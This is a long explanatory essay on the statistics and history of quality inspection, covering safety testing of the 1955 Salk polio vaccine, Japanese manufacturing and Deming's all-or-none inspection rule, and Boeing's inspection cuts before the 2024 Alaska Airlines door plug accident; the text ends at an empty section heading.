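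Laboratory staff tracked the treatment by diluting samples and checking whether they could still infect tissue cultures. *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, 1956) describes a typical case. At the start, half a millionth of a cubic centimetre (cc) contained one infectious dose, enough virus to infect half of the cultures. After two and a half days, one dose took half a cc. After that, there was too little live virus for the routine test to measure.

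Up to then, the amount of live virus had fallen by about the same factor every day, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Salk extended the line to predict that by the sixth day there would be one infectious dose in 125 million cc. A child's injection was 1 cc. He wrote that treating the virus for three times as long as it took to reach the limit of measurement would guarantee "absolute safety".

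The line is straight only if formaldehyde reaches every virus particle equally well. Cornfield and colleagues worked out what would happen if bits of tissue completely shielded a tiny fraction of the particles. The table compares the two cases.

| Days of treatment | Volume with one infectious dose, if the line is straight | The same, with some virus shielded |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 cc | 0.5 cc |
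| 4 | 2,000 cc | 49 cc |
| 6 | 125,000,000 cc | 50 cc |

The two curves are nearly identical for as long as anyone can measure them. After that, the shielded virus survives no matter how long the treatment lasts.

Real production records were no better a guide. Cornfield and colleagues examined five successive lots that one manufacturer made from 104 separately tested components. Twelve components had failed their first test for live virus after the treatment should have killed all of it. Early on, their curves looked much like those of components that had passed.

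Nobody established for certain why Cutter's vaccine contained live virus. According to TIME's *Cutter Verdict* (1955), the official investigation blamed inadequate inactivation but could not find the exact reasons. Offit reports that Salk later blamed poor filtration, which left cell debris in the vaccine that shielded the virus from formaldehyde. A popular account by Roos describes clumped proteins instead. Either would invalidate the extrapolation in the way Cornfield and colleagues describe.

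### The rule of three

Without a reliable extrapolation, safety depended on testing samples. Suppose a share p of all items is defective and an inspector tests n of them at random. The chance of finding no defects is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest defect rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

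For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n items show no defect, the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is about 3/n.

A clean sample of 300 therefore rules out only defect rates above 1%. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 300 will contain no defects 97% of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰). Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean checks.

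Cornfield and colleagues reached the same figure for vaccine. To be 95% confident that fewer than one cc in 100,000 contained live virus, they required about 300 consecutive lots to test clean, with 1,000 cc tested from each, or about 300,000 cc in total. The 40 lots the government had released by 27 April averaged about 260,000 cc, so testing a single lot to that standard would have used up all of it.

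Tests on people had the same limit. Before the 1954 trial, Salk injected about 7,500 children in the Pittsburgh area with commercially made vaccine, and none was harmed. By the rule of three, that result excludes a rate of harm above 1 in 2,500 with 95% confidence. Cutter's vaccine later paralysed 61 of about 400,000 people injected, or about 1 in 6,600. At that rate, a test on 7,500 children would have about a one-in-three chance of finding no paralysis.

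In the much larger 1954 trial, about half a million children received the vaccine, with no sign of extra paralysis in the following weeks. All of the vaccine came from Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, the two largest producers. Cutter had made lots that passed the tests, but the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity behind the trial, left them out to reduce variation. A clean record puts an upper limit on the defect rate only for the process that produced it, so the trial could not show that Cutter's process was safe.

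The rule also assumes that the test detects every defect, whether the defect is live virus or a rare harmful action by an AI system. If the test detects only 80% of defects, the 300,000 checks become 375,000. Sampling is also more likely to miss defects that clump together. If vaccine contains five live particles per litre, a 500 cc sample misses them all 8% of the time when they are scattered at random, and 78% of the time when they stick together in clumps of ten.

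The test may also have been unable to detect some of the virus. Cornfield and colleagues mention a suggestion that formaldehyde hardened the protein around some virus particles, so that they could not grow in a tissue culture but could still escape the protein inside a body. They knew of no evidence for or against it. Langmuir and colleagues strongly suspected that a vaccine lot from another company, Wyeth, had caused several cases, but repeated tests in different laboratories found no virus in it.

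### From the field trial to the licence

For the 1954 trial, the manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's laboratory and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control each had to test every lot, and the charity's vaccine committee then had to approve it. Two of the first six lots failed the government's tests and another two failed the manufacturer's, so the committee postponed the trial by four weeks. When it let the trial go ahead, it said that any remaining infectiousness was too slight for practicable laboratory methods to measure. This was accurate, but it reflected the limits of the tests as much as the safety of the vaccine.

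After the vaccine was licensed, the government laboratory relied on the manufacturers' own records to release most lots. It had completed tissue culture tests on only about half of the lots and monkey tests on six. This was far less testing than in 1954, but the Public Health Service regularly released other vaccines based on paperwork. It had joined the triple testing partly to gain experience with an experimental product, and it returned to its usual practice after licensing.

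It is less clear whether the government also dropped a requirement that several consecutive lots pass. The agency's official chronology mentions no such rule for the trial or the licence. Cornfield and colleagues report that the trial used two lots made between lots that had failed, which would have broken any rule of this kind. (Specialists later re-read the slides and decided that all four lots had probably been clean.)

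A bigger gap was that manufacturers did not have to report failed lots and submitted records only for the lots they wanted to sell. Suppose that a company's vaccine always contains one live particle per litre and that the company tests 1,000 cc of each lot. By chance, about 37 lots in 100 will pass. The company discards the other 63 and sends the regulator 37 clean records, covering 37,000 cc without a trace of virus. By the rule of three, the regulator could conclude that at most one cc in 12,000 is contaminated. The true figure is one in 1,000, in the lots that passed as well as the ones that failed.

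In this example, the discarded lots are the only evidence that anything is wrong. Cornfield and colleagues also used a producer with one particle per litre to show why a regulator must check past results as well as the current lot. After the outbreak, manufacturers opened their full records, and the Public Health Service learned that live virus had turned up fairly often after the treatment should have been complete.

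Diane Meier, Morrison and Barker, who are relatives and a former student of Paul Meier, wrote *Covid-19 vaccine safety and the public trust*, which credits him with discovering that one manufacturer had hidden safety data from the public. But the required records did not cover failed lots, so a company could leave them unreported to the regulator without hiding anything.

### Haste more than cost

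There is good evidence that haste contributed to the lighter checks, but little that anyone was trying to save money on testing. According to Meier, Morrison and Barker, polio was paralysing 13,000 to 20,000 American children a year in the early 1950s, and the licences came within three hours of the trial results. The government laboratory had been reviewing records since January so that vaccine could be ready for the summer. The charity had ordered up to 27 million cc of vaccine the previous August, before anyone knew whether it worked, to keep the manufacturers in production.

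Haste was only one of the reasons. The Public Health Service acknowledged that the original plan had relied on the treatment for a wide margin of safety. Anyone who trusted Salk's straight line had little reason to accept a delay for repeated testing. Treanor (2006), reviewing Offit's book *The Cutter Incident*, lists the manufacturers' incomplete understanding of the process among several causes. According to TIME, the Surgeon General told reporters that investigators had found no deliberate short cuts at Cutter. A jury later heard that all five manufacturers had struggled to kill the virus, and it found that Cutter had not been negligent.

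The 1954 safeguards might have stopped at least some of the bad lots. According to Cornfield and colleagues, when laboratories retested 16 of Cutter's 17 lots after the outbreak, all six lots investigators had linked to excess cases tested positive for live virus. TIME's earlier summary of the official report mentions live virus in only three of the six. The retesting laboratories knew they were looking for a real problem, and some used monkeys treated with cortisone to make them more sensitive, so the routine 1954 tests could well have found less.

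### Testing after Cutter

The Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination on 7 May, and vaccine began to return a week later. Under the revised rules, manufacturers had to test larger and more uniform samples and repeat the test on the finished vaccine. Cornfield and colleagues describe two tests of 500 cc for each of the three virus strains, followed by a test of 1,500 cc of the combined vaccine. If the tests detect every live particle in their samples, vaccine with five live particles per litre has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all three tests, but vaccine with one live particle in 100,000 cc would still pass more than 97% of the time.

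The government therefore changed both what it examined and how much it tested. Before releasing a lot, a new expert committee considered how consistent the plant's results had been, and government scientists began working in the six manufacturers' plants. The Public Health Service compared vaccines to jet engines, which are safeguarded mainly by testing during production, with a final test in addition. It saw little value in repeating the manufacturers' tests.

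The committee had no exact definition of consistency, so Cornfield and colleagues proposed one. If 20 lots in a row pass a test of 4,500 cc each, a regulator can be about 99% confident that fewer than five cc in 100,000 contain live virus. They declined to say what rate was acceptable, but they showed why it had to be very low. In the 1954 trial areas, polio had paralysed about 50 in 100,000 children aged five to nine, and the vaccine prevented at least half of these cases. A vaccine that paralysed 25 in 100,000 could therefore cancel out its own benefit for the year. Cutter's vaccine had paralysed about 40 people, including infected contacts, for every 100,000 injected.

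They also rejected the usual industrial method of choosing a sample size, which balances the cost of testing against the cost of mistakes, because they saw no common scale for comparing the price of a test with the paralysis of a child.

Manufacturers released 37.5 million cc of vaccine between late May 1955 and the end of the year, and Cornfield and colleagues knew of no further polio cases caused by the vaccine. This is far more evidence than any laboratory sample could provide, but it came from injecting the public. Cornfield and colleagues cautioned that this evidence cannot separate the effects of better tests and safer production, because both changed at the same time.

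## Japanese factories and Deming's rule for when to inspect

After the Cutter outbreak, American regulators relied less on testing finished vaccine and more on watching how the plants made it. Japanese makers of cars and electronics were starting to make a similar change with ordinary goods, and by 1980 some of their customers had stopped inspecting deliveries. This is the best-known case of quality rising as inspection declined. Some of the most detailed figures come from an American company that bought memory chips.

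### Hewlett-Packard's memory chips

In 1977 Hewlett-Packard began making a computer that used 16K RAMs, memory chips that each stored about 16,000 bits. According to an account reprinted in *Thoughts about the Art Fong narrative memoir* (House, 2012), American firms had invented these chips but could not supply enough acceptable ones, so Hewlett-Packard somewhat reluctantly bought from Japan as well. On 25 March 1980 Richard Anderson, a vice-president at Hewlett-Packard, told a seminar in Washington how the chips from three Japanese and three American suppliers had performed.

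The comparison comes from Hewlett-Packard's records as a buyer, not from an experiment. The company put chips of the same type through its usual incoming inspection, then tracked how often they failed in use. *Manufacturing* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1983), a study for the US Congress, reproduces the results.

| Supplier | Failed incoming inspection | Failed in use, per 1,000 hours | Hewlett-Packard's overall score |
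|---|---|---|---|
| Japan 1 | 0% | 0.010% | 89.9 |
| Japan 2 | 0% | 0.019% | 87.2 |
| Japan 3 | 0% | 0.012% | 87.2 |
| US 1 | 0.19% | 0.090% | 86.1 |
| US 2 | 0.11% | 0.059% | 63.3 |
| US 3 | 0.19% | 0.267% | 48.1 |

On average the American chips failed in use about ten times as often as the Japanese ones. In a machine with 1,000 chips that runs all year, that is about 12 failures instead of one. The best American supplier still came close to the Japanese in the overall score because it covers ten factors, including price and delivery. The Japanese chips could have had some defects despite the zeros, since by the rule of three, 10,000 chips without a reject would only exclude defect rates above 0.03%.

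There was reason to suspect the test results, because the Electronic Industries Association of Japan had organised the seminar and Hewlett-Packard stood to gain from pressing its American suppliers to improve. The American chip industry nonetheless accepted the results as valid but disputed what they meant. Its spokesmen accused Japanese firms of "quality dumping", by which they meant sorting their output and sending the best chips to important customers such as Hewlett-Packard. They argued that once the American firms had gone out of business, the Japanese would raise their prices and ship their normal, poorer chips.

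The Office of Technology Assessment found quality dumping implausible as a general strategy, because the worse chips would have had to go to other buyers, and the Japanese firms would have risked losing their other markets, including their home market. Its contractor also collected figures from other buyers of 16K chips, who rejected an average of 0.87% of Japanese chips and 1.7% of American ones. The American chips also failed in use more than four times as often. Hewlett-Packard reported far fewer rejects than these buyers for both Japanese and American chips. Quality dumping would explain only the low Japanese figure, while a less demanding inspection would explain both.

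The Japanese lead did not extend to the older 4K memory chips. Buyers rejected 1.07% of those from the one Japanese supplier in the survey and 0.53% of those from the American suppliers. Quality also varied widely between shipments, and even the best suppliers of 16K chips had some lots five times worse than their best.

American firms then improved quickly. Hewlett-Packard ran chips hot for a time to provoke early failures, a procedure called burn-in. The share of American chips that failed after burn-in dropped from 0.97% in the first half of 1980 to 0.35% in the second, while the Japanese share stayed at about 0.25%. The speed of the improvement suggests that American firms had been capable of better quality all along, but the figures don't show whether they were now making better chips or discarding more bad ones.

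Intel did both. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) describes how the company hired more test engineers, bought better testers and adopted some Japanese methods of controlling production. Its delivered chips had fewer defects, and some customers stopped inspecting them. By mid-1984 Intel had also doubled its yield, the share of chips coming off the line that work, but only to about 50%. In 1986 Japanese firms averaged about 75%, and American firms about 60%. Testing can protect customers equally well whether the yield is 50% or 75%, but a company has to make two chips for each one it can sell at 50%, compared with 1.33 at 75%. Intel did not match Japanese manufacturing until the early 1990s, after closing eight factories and reorganising the rest.

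House credits a measuring instrument for much of the Japanese lead. Hewlett-Packard's joint venture in Japan sold a test set that monitored how deeply chemicals had penetrated the silicon, and Japanese chip makers bought it when American ones showed no interest. If House is right, much of the lead came from measuring the process more closely. But House had worked for the company behind the instrument, and Japanese firms were also automating their plants and keeping them cleaner, so it is hard to say how much the instrument contributed.

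### Catching faults where they arise

At Toyota, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord beside the assembly line. A team leader comes to help, and if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the line stops. The cause is easiest to find within a minute of the mistake, and stopping the line prevents the same fault in the next 50 cars, although it means one loose bolt can idle many people. The principle came from the founding family's automatic looms, which stopped by themselves when a thread broke.

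Other methods make a mistake impossible or obvious. A fixture can be shaped so that a part fits only the right way round. Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who taught at Toyota, told of workers who sometimes forgot one of the two small springs in a switch. To fix this, the workers put two springs in a dish before starting each switch. If a spring was still in the dish at the end, the switch was missing one. Baudin (2017) points out in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* that devices like these check every part without delaying production or adding labour, though they may check less thoroughly than an inspector would.

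According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Japanese electronics firms also often did without some of the inspectors along the line and let each worker accept or reject the parts that arrived. The firms trained workers for this. Matsushita, for example, gave new assembly workers a month of training, including a week on quality control, while an American worker typically got a few minutes of instruction from a foreman.

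Japanese buyers normally tested every part from a new supplier, then moved to samples if the results were good. They might stop checking altogether if the defect rate stayed below 0.01% and few parts failed later in production. These steps resemble the American military's rules for reduced inspection, except that the military's rules did not let inspection end. Suppliers also investigated small problems. One Japanese chip maker surprised an American buyer by sending a team of engineers to look into a batch that was 0.25% defective.

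Some faults start too early for any of these checks to catch. Juran estimated in 1978 that 20–40% of television failures in use came from design, 40–65% from component quality, and only 15–20% from final assembly. An inspector at the end of the line can find a badly assembled set, but not a circuit that will overheat in two years. Japanese designers used lower voltages and fewer parts, so less could go wrong.

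But Japanese factories still inspected their products. Chip makers tested heavily during production and ran their own burn-in tests, so a buyer who stopped checking was relying partly on the seller's checks. Baudin (2012) notes in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* that even the best car makers test every engine before installing it and have people look over the paint. The case supports moving checks closer to the work and dropping those that rarely find anything. It is weaker evidence for cutting inspection in general, since the Office of Technology Assessment does not say how many inspectors Japanese firms removed.

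### Deming's case against relying on inspection

Deming taught eight-day courses in statistical methods to 1,100 Japanese engineers between 1950 and 1952, and lectured to the heads of their companies. *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (Deming, 1969) reports spectacular results within a year, including a steel company that used 28% less coal per ton. The examples are Deming's own, and he does not compare these companies with any that did not take part. The Office of Technology Assessment found that Japanese electronics firms seldom mentioned statistics when describing their quality control, so the lectures to managers may have mattered more than the statistical techniques.

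Deming later condensed the lessons into 14 points for managers. The third begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality", as quoted in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*. The argument is that an item is already good or bad by the time an inspector looks at it, and removing the bad ones does not change the process that will make more. Hunter, in *Inspection is too late*, adds that inspection is still useful for gathering data, such as whether a process has drifted or a change has improved it.

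Deming also thought that inspection led managers to blame the wrong people. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), he attributes about 85% of trouble to the system, including poor materials, hasty design and bad lighting, and 15% to causes specific to a worker or machine. These percentages are rough estimates from experience, but if they are roughly right, workers cannot prevent most of the defects in an inspector's log by being more careful. When a process's variation is all due to chance, showing workers each defective item demoralises them and leads them to adjust machines that they should leave alone. Shewhart had treated such variation as something to leave to chance. Deming agreed that workers should leave it alone, but thought that managers had a duty to reduce it.

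None of this justified simply dismissing the inspectors. Deming mentions a company that "reduced" its defects by eliminating eight inspectors out of ten, and comments that this works until the defective items come back with claims. According to Baudin, Deming also made exceptions where nobody knew how to build quality into a process, and gave integrated circuits and a bank's calculations as examples. Memory chips, the product behind the most famous evidence of Japanese quality, are integrated circuits, so Deming expected manufacturers to go on sorting them.

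In 1969, Deming listed sampling as a useful technique because it protected buyers who would actually screen the lots that failed. By 1986, in the book *Out of the Crisis*, Deming considered it a waste of money and offered a rule for choosing between checking everything and checking nothing.

### The all-or-none rule

Let p be the share of incoming parts that are defective, k1 the cost of checking one part, and k2 the cost of an escape, here a defective part that gets into the product. A defective part needs replacing whenever someone finds it, at a cost of k. The average cost per part is then

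with a check: k1 + p × k

without a check: p × (k2 + k)

The replacement cost appears on both lines and cancels out. Checking is cheaper when p × k2 is greater than k1, which means p is greater than k1/k2. This ratio is the break-even defect rate. The company should check every part if the defect rate is above it, and no parts if the rate is below it.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so the break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, yet the company tested them all. Each set contained 60 circuits, so the unnecessary tests added nearly $18 to the cost of a set. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even rate was 0.05%, and 0.1% of transactions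 had mistakes, so checking every one saved money.

The rule is to check every item or none because the average saving from each check is the same. If a check costs $50, an escape costs $2,000 and 4% of items are defective, then each check costs $50 and prevents an average loss of $80, whether it is the first or the last. Satterthwaite and Grad had made a similar point about lots that are all of the same quality. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, published in 1966, gives an all-or-none result for a production line with several stages, under certain conditions.

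Deming's version depends on these assumptions:

- The decision concerns one kind of part.
- The company tests the finished product before it leaves. A defective part always makes the product fail this test, and a good part never does.
- The company has a supply of replacement parts.
- The process that makes the parts is in statistical control, which means that their defect rate varies only by chance.

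Statistical control matters most because it makes the defect rate p a single number that will still apply next week. Papadakis, who analysed manufacturing examples of the rule in 1985, considers it critical that nothing made while the process was out of control reaches the inspection point. If a worn tool makes 30% of one day's parts defective, a yearly average of 0.5% doesn't help the company decide what to do with that day's parts.

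A sample is also useless when the process is in control, because each part then has the same independent chance of being defective. An inspector who finds two bad parts among 50 learns nothing about the other 950. Case and Keats proved this in 1982 for lots whose number of defects follows the binomial distribution, as it does when the process is stable.

Deming's rule assumes that a final test stops every defective part from reaching a customer, so k2 is only the cost of repairing a product that is still in the factory. The Office of Technology Assessment gives typical costs from 1980 for dealing with a faulty component: $5 once it is on a circuit board, $50 in a finished system and $500 after delivery. With a 30-cent test, the break-even defect rate is 6% if the fault is found on the board, 0.6% in the system and 0.06% after delivery. A company that uses the $5 figure when its faults reach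 customers will stop testing at a defect rate 100 times too high.

Even $500 covers only the direct expense. Baudin calls the formula logically unimpeachable but says that the main cost of a defect is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. Deming likewise wrote in 1975 that nobody could put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness and the loss of future business. His rule therefore requires a number that he thought nobody could supply. This hardly matters for cheap parts and costly repairs, because any reasonable guess gives the same answer. It matters much more when p is close to the break-even rate, or when a defect that escapes detection could injure someone.

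### A checker who misses defects

The rule so far assumes a perfect checker. If the checker has detection rate d, the company pays for the check and also for the defects that get past it:

with a check: k1 + (1 − d) × p × k2

without a check: p × k2

(This leaves out replacement costs, which matter little when they are small compared with k2.) Checking now saves money only if d × p × k2 is greater than k1, so the break-even defect rate rises to k1/(d × k2). If a check costs $50 and a defect that gets through costs $2,000, the break-even rate is 2.5% with a perfect checker and 5% with one who catches half of the defects. The table gives the average cost per item.

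| Share defective | No check | Perfect checker | Checker who catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | $50 | $60 |
| 3% | $60 | $50 | $80 |
| 4% | $80 | $50 | $90 |
| 6% | $120 | $50 | $110 |

False rejections also raise the break-even rate. If a check catches every defect but also rejects 1% of the good items, and each false rejection costs $500 to sort out, the check effectively costs about $55 and the break-even rate is about 2.7%.

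Companies can easily underestimate p, because they usually know it only from what their checkers find. Suppose that 6% of items are defective and the checker catches half, so only 3% are logged as defective. A manager who compares this 3% with 5%, the break-even rate for a checker that catches half, will stop the checks even though they are saving money. The manager should correct both figures for missed defects or neither. The logged 3% is above 2.5%, the break-even rate for a perfect checker, so the check pays. Each catch costs $50/0.03, or about $1,670, and prevents a $2,000 loss.

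People also miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. In the 2005 baggage-search experiment, they found 93% of targets when targets were most common and 70% when they were rarest. At those detection rates, the $50 check breaks even at defect rates of 2.7% and 3.6%, respectively. As a process improves and defects become rarer, human checks therefore need a higher defect rate to pay for themselves.

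The formula can also lead a company to drop a check that is failing only because of neglect. If 4% of items are defective, a checker who catches 80% of the defects saves the company $14 per item after the cost of the check. If overwork lowers the detection rate to 50%, the check loses $10 per item, and under the rule the company should drop it. But the company would do better to restore the checker's attention, as long as this costs less than $14 per item. Deming's rule only compares the present check with no check, so a manager has to look for the better check separately.

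### When checking some items is best

Inspecting either every item or none is cheapest when items are defective independently of one another, with the same probability, and the total cost is the sum of a cost for each item. This remains true if the checker makes mistakes, provided that the mistakes are also independent. When these conditions don't hold, checking only some of the items can be cheaper.

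Sampling is most clearly useful when a process is not in control. In the earlier example, 95 of 100 lots are 0.5% defective and five are 10% defective. The average is just under 1%, well below the 2.5% break-even rate when a check costs $50 and a missed defect costs $2,000, so a company that looks only at the average would check nothing. That costs $19.50 per item, while checking everything costs $50. The sampling plan from that example, which tests 50 items from each lot and allows at most one defect, lowers the cost to about $15 per item because a bad sample probably comes from a bad lot.

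The total cost may also not be the sum of the costs of individual items. A customer might tolerate a few bad items a year but cancel the contract if there are more, so the cheapest policy could be to check enough items to stay under that limit. A company might also have only 10 inspectors for work that needs 30. It then has to choose which items they check, and the rule helps only if the company can estimate p and k2 separately for each kind of item.

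SPC for Excel warns that even when Deming's rule calls for no inspection, a company must still inspect enough incoming material to know that its supplier's process remains in control. Otherwise the company is relying on an old estimate of the defect rate, p, and nobody will notice when it changes.

This kind of monitoring is difficult when a supplier's parts are rarely defective. Baudin gives the example of a car parts supplier that has delivered a million units, three of them defective, and now sends 1,000 a day. If nothing has changed, the next day's lot has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 parts and finding no defects raises that chance only to 99.7%, and reaching 99.9% takes 760. Baudin recommends accepting the lots unchecked but treating a single defective part as evidence that the supplier's process has changed. The buyer then reports the problem and inspects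 every part until quality has recovered. Western Electric's handbook also had inspectors check everything when process controls broke down, but warned that this was almost never economical.

Some processes never improve enough for inspection to stop. In the cases Papadakis analysed, manufacturers who followed Deming's rule saved money by inspecting every item, because their defect rates were above the break-even point. Deming hoped they would then improve the process until they could stop. Several had not done so over a long period, and Papadakis concluded that full inspection would remain necessary indefinitely.

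## Boeing's cuts to inspection and the 2024 door plug accident

In the late 2010s Boeing tried to make its assembly work so reliable that inspectors could stop checking much of it, as Japanese car and electronics factories had done. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 over Oregon because four bolts were missing. The evidence linking the accident to this effort is weaker than it first appears, although many critics connected the two. But the accident is a clear example of a required inspection that never happened, with no sign that it had been missed.

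### The plan to remove second-person checks

Assembling an airliner takes tens of thousands of separate jobs, and at Boeing an inspector typically signed off each one after the mechanic finished. According to Gates (2019), in *Boeing revamps quality control*, the company had just over 3,000 inspectors in the Seattle area and planned to cut about 450 posts in 2019 and possibly a similar number in 2020. The 900 cuts mentioned in later accounts are therefore the upper end of a two-year plan. Boeing said it would move the displaced inspectors to other work, and it does not seem to have published how many posts it actually cut.

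The machinists' union says Boeing removed 3,200 of the 14,300 inspections per plane on the 737 Max between 2017 and 2019, or about 22% (Tully, 2024, *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union*).

Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, Boeing's vice-president of quality, had worked for the carmakers Ford and Toyota. He argued that with better tools and simpler tasks, mechanics could do a job right the first time and confirm it themselves. One tool, an electronic ribbon, measured the gaps between the wing and body of a 787 at 120 bolts and sent the results directly to the workshop that made the filler pieces. Mechanics had previously measured the gaps by trial and error and written them in a ledger. Inspectors kept checking every plane until Boeing's data showed few defects, and after that checked only occasionally. Gonzalez-Beltran expected that for many jobs they would check "once every 100 parts or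 every 1,000 parts". An internal document gave managers another reason for the change, which was that mechanics would no longer have to wait for an inspector.

Gonzalez-Beltran also said that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at finding defects. This is plausible, but it is a poor argument for dropping them. Without inspectors, mechanics would have to leave 87% fewer defects to keep the number of undetected defects from rising. Boeing's own chart showed 20% fewer defects per plane in 2018 than in 2017.

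Boeing's better argument was that it was dropping inspections only where defects were already rare, but that depends on accurate defect counts. The union accused managers of pressing inspectors to have faults fixed without recording them, then using the low counts to justify removing inspections. In December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, confirmed a complaint that Boeing employees had reworked faulty wiring without recording it. It had already confirmed a similar complaint. Gonzalez-Beltran called these isolated cases, and two complaints don't show that the 20% was false. But Boeing's approach, like the American military's rules for reduced inspection, had the weakness of relying on the inspectors' own records.

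### The regulator's objections and what Boeing restored

The FAA approves the manufacturer's quality system and audits some of the work, but it relies on the manufacturer to check that each plane matches the approved design. In 2023 it had five inspectors assigned to 737 production, when Boeing's plant in Renton made about 30 to 38 of the planes a month. The manufacturer also writes many of the detailed rules. The FAA approves Boeing's high-level procedures in advance, but Boeing only has to notify it of changes to lower-level instructions, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024).

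The subcommittee's documents conflict with Gonzalez-Beltran's 2019 statement that the FAA endorsed the changes. In 2016 the FAA objected to a 2015 Boeing policy that let manufacturing technicians accept certain tests without the authority to do so. In November 2017 it wrote that replacing inspections with "verifications", which show compliance indirectly through data, was not acceptable.

In April 2019 Boeing agreed to let a union committee review each removal of inspections. Committee members took ten cases to the FAA in 2020, and in May 2021 the FAA found against Boeing. The agency could find no process Boeing used to justify removing a mandatory inspection, and it found that Boeing had given inspection authority to mechanics without the right training or certification. It also ruled that inspectors could not accept a test of a plane's systems by reviewing documents alone, because someone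 who had not watched the test could not tell whether the recorded results were accurate.

The programme seems to have mostly ended after that. According to Fortune (2024), Boeing said it had restored the inspections and had 20% more inspectors than in 2019, which Tully puts at around 3,600. In early 2024, the union was still asking Boeing to restore thousands of inspections. A whistleblower told the subcommittee that Boeing had restored many of them but that some processes still had none. Boeing probably restored a substantial share of the inspections, but not all of them.

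### How the plug left the factory without its bolts

A door plug is a panel, about 29 by 59 inches, that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Four bolts keep it from sliding upward out of the fittings that hold it in place. This account of the events of September 2023 comes from *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents.

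Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems installed the plug, with its bolts, in Kansas. On 1 September, the day after the fuselage reached Renton, a routine Boeing inspection found five faulty rivets beside the plug. On 6 September a mechanic and a quality inspector working for Spirit recorded that the rivets had been replaced, but Boeing's quality staff found that someone had only painted over them. The mechanic had confused the plane with another one.

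To replace the rivets, workers had to take out the plug's four bolts and open it. Boeing's rules required a removal record for this. The record would have cancelled the earlier acceptance of the plug, listed the steps for refitting it, and required an inspector to sign off the result. On 17 September someone noted in Boeing's problem-tracking tool that any removal had to be written up first.

The next morning, another entry in the same tool noted that a mechanic was opening the door. Nobody created a removal record. The only member of the 24-person door team experienced with plugs was on leave that day and the next. None of the workers who gave statements said they knew who had opened the plug.

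Spirit's workers then replaced the rivets. On the evening of 19 September, somebody closed the plug without its bolts while no door team members were on duty. At about 18:39, a Boeing employee texted colleagues a photograph as they discussed how to restore the cabin interior. The photograph shows three of the four bolt positions empty and the fourth hidden from view.

On 20 September a Boeing inspector gave final approval to the job that had started with the discovery of the rivets. The inspector later told investigators that this meant checking that the steps of the rivet repair had been signed off, not looking at the plane. The review was nominal, though by then it was too late to look at the plug because wall panels already covered it.

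As another safeguard, Boeing staff who defer part of a job are supposed to mark which steps remain. In this case they marked every step but the last as complete, so the paperwork did not include another examination of the area after the repair. The NTSB concluded that correct marking might have led someone to notice the missing bolts, because the repeated steps would have included a visual check for faults such as open holes.

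Alaska Airlines received the plane about three months before the accident. The plug moved upward by fractions of an inch over many flights, until it separated about six minutes after take-off from Portland. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. According to Good Morning America, the NTSB said even one properly installed bolt could have prevented the separation.

### Training, guidance and oversight

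The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal process consistently.

The instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases in which workers needed a record. Boeing had substantively revised it 11 times in ten years and had sent 12 alerts about it since 2020, including a reminder to all employees eight weeks before somebody opened the plug.

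Door team members learned on the job, with no list of tasks to master and no record of what they had practised. From 2022 until the accident plane was built, workers at Renton documented opening or removing a plug on only six planes, so new staff rarely saw it done. A Boeing executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about 50% to 25–30% in a decade. Boeing had not formally assessed the risks of that change.

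The NTSB named the FAA's weak oversight as a contributing factor. Since 2018 the FAA had dealt with 16 compliance problems involving the removal instruction. But in the year ending September 2023, its auditors alleged 68 violations at Renton without specifically citing that instruction in any of them.

After the accident, the FAA audited Boeing more thoroughly. It usually gives Boeing one or two weeks' notice of an audit, but in January 2024 it gave about 48 hours' notice and sent about 35 people for six weeks. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), the auditors alleged 97 violations by Boeing and 21 by Spirit, and recorded 23 examples of employees who did not follow a process or lacked proficiency. The audit's scope differed somewhat from that of routine audits, but the findings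 suggest that a more thorough audit could have found many of the faults earlier. The subcommittee also learned that some Boeing staff who made parts and sub-assemblies were still allowed to inspect their own work. The FAA acknowledged that this looked like a conflict of interest.

In 2024 the FAA capped 737 Max production at 38 a month, put more inspectors in the plants and began hiring others. Its wider reforms are still under way in 2026. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in October 2024 that the FAA was poor at spotting repeated problems, and the FAA's target dates for fixing this and related weaknesses run from September 2025 to March 2028. Boeing has until 2027 to set up a required system for managing safety risks. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that work done out of sequence, as the rivet repair was, has fallen by 75% since February 2024.

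### Did fewer inspectors cause the accident?

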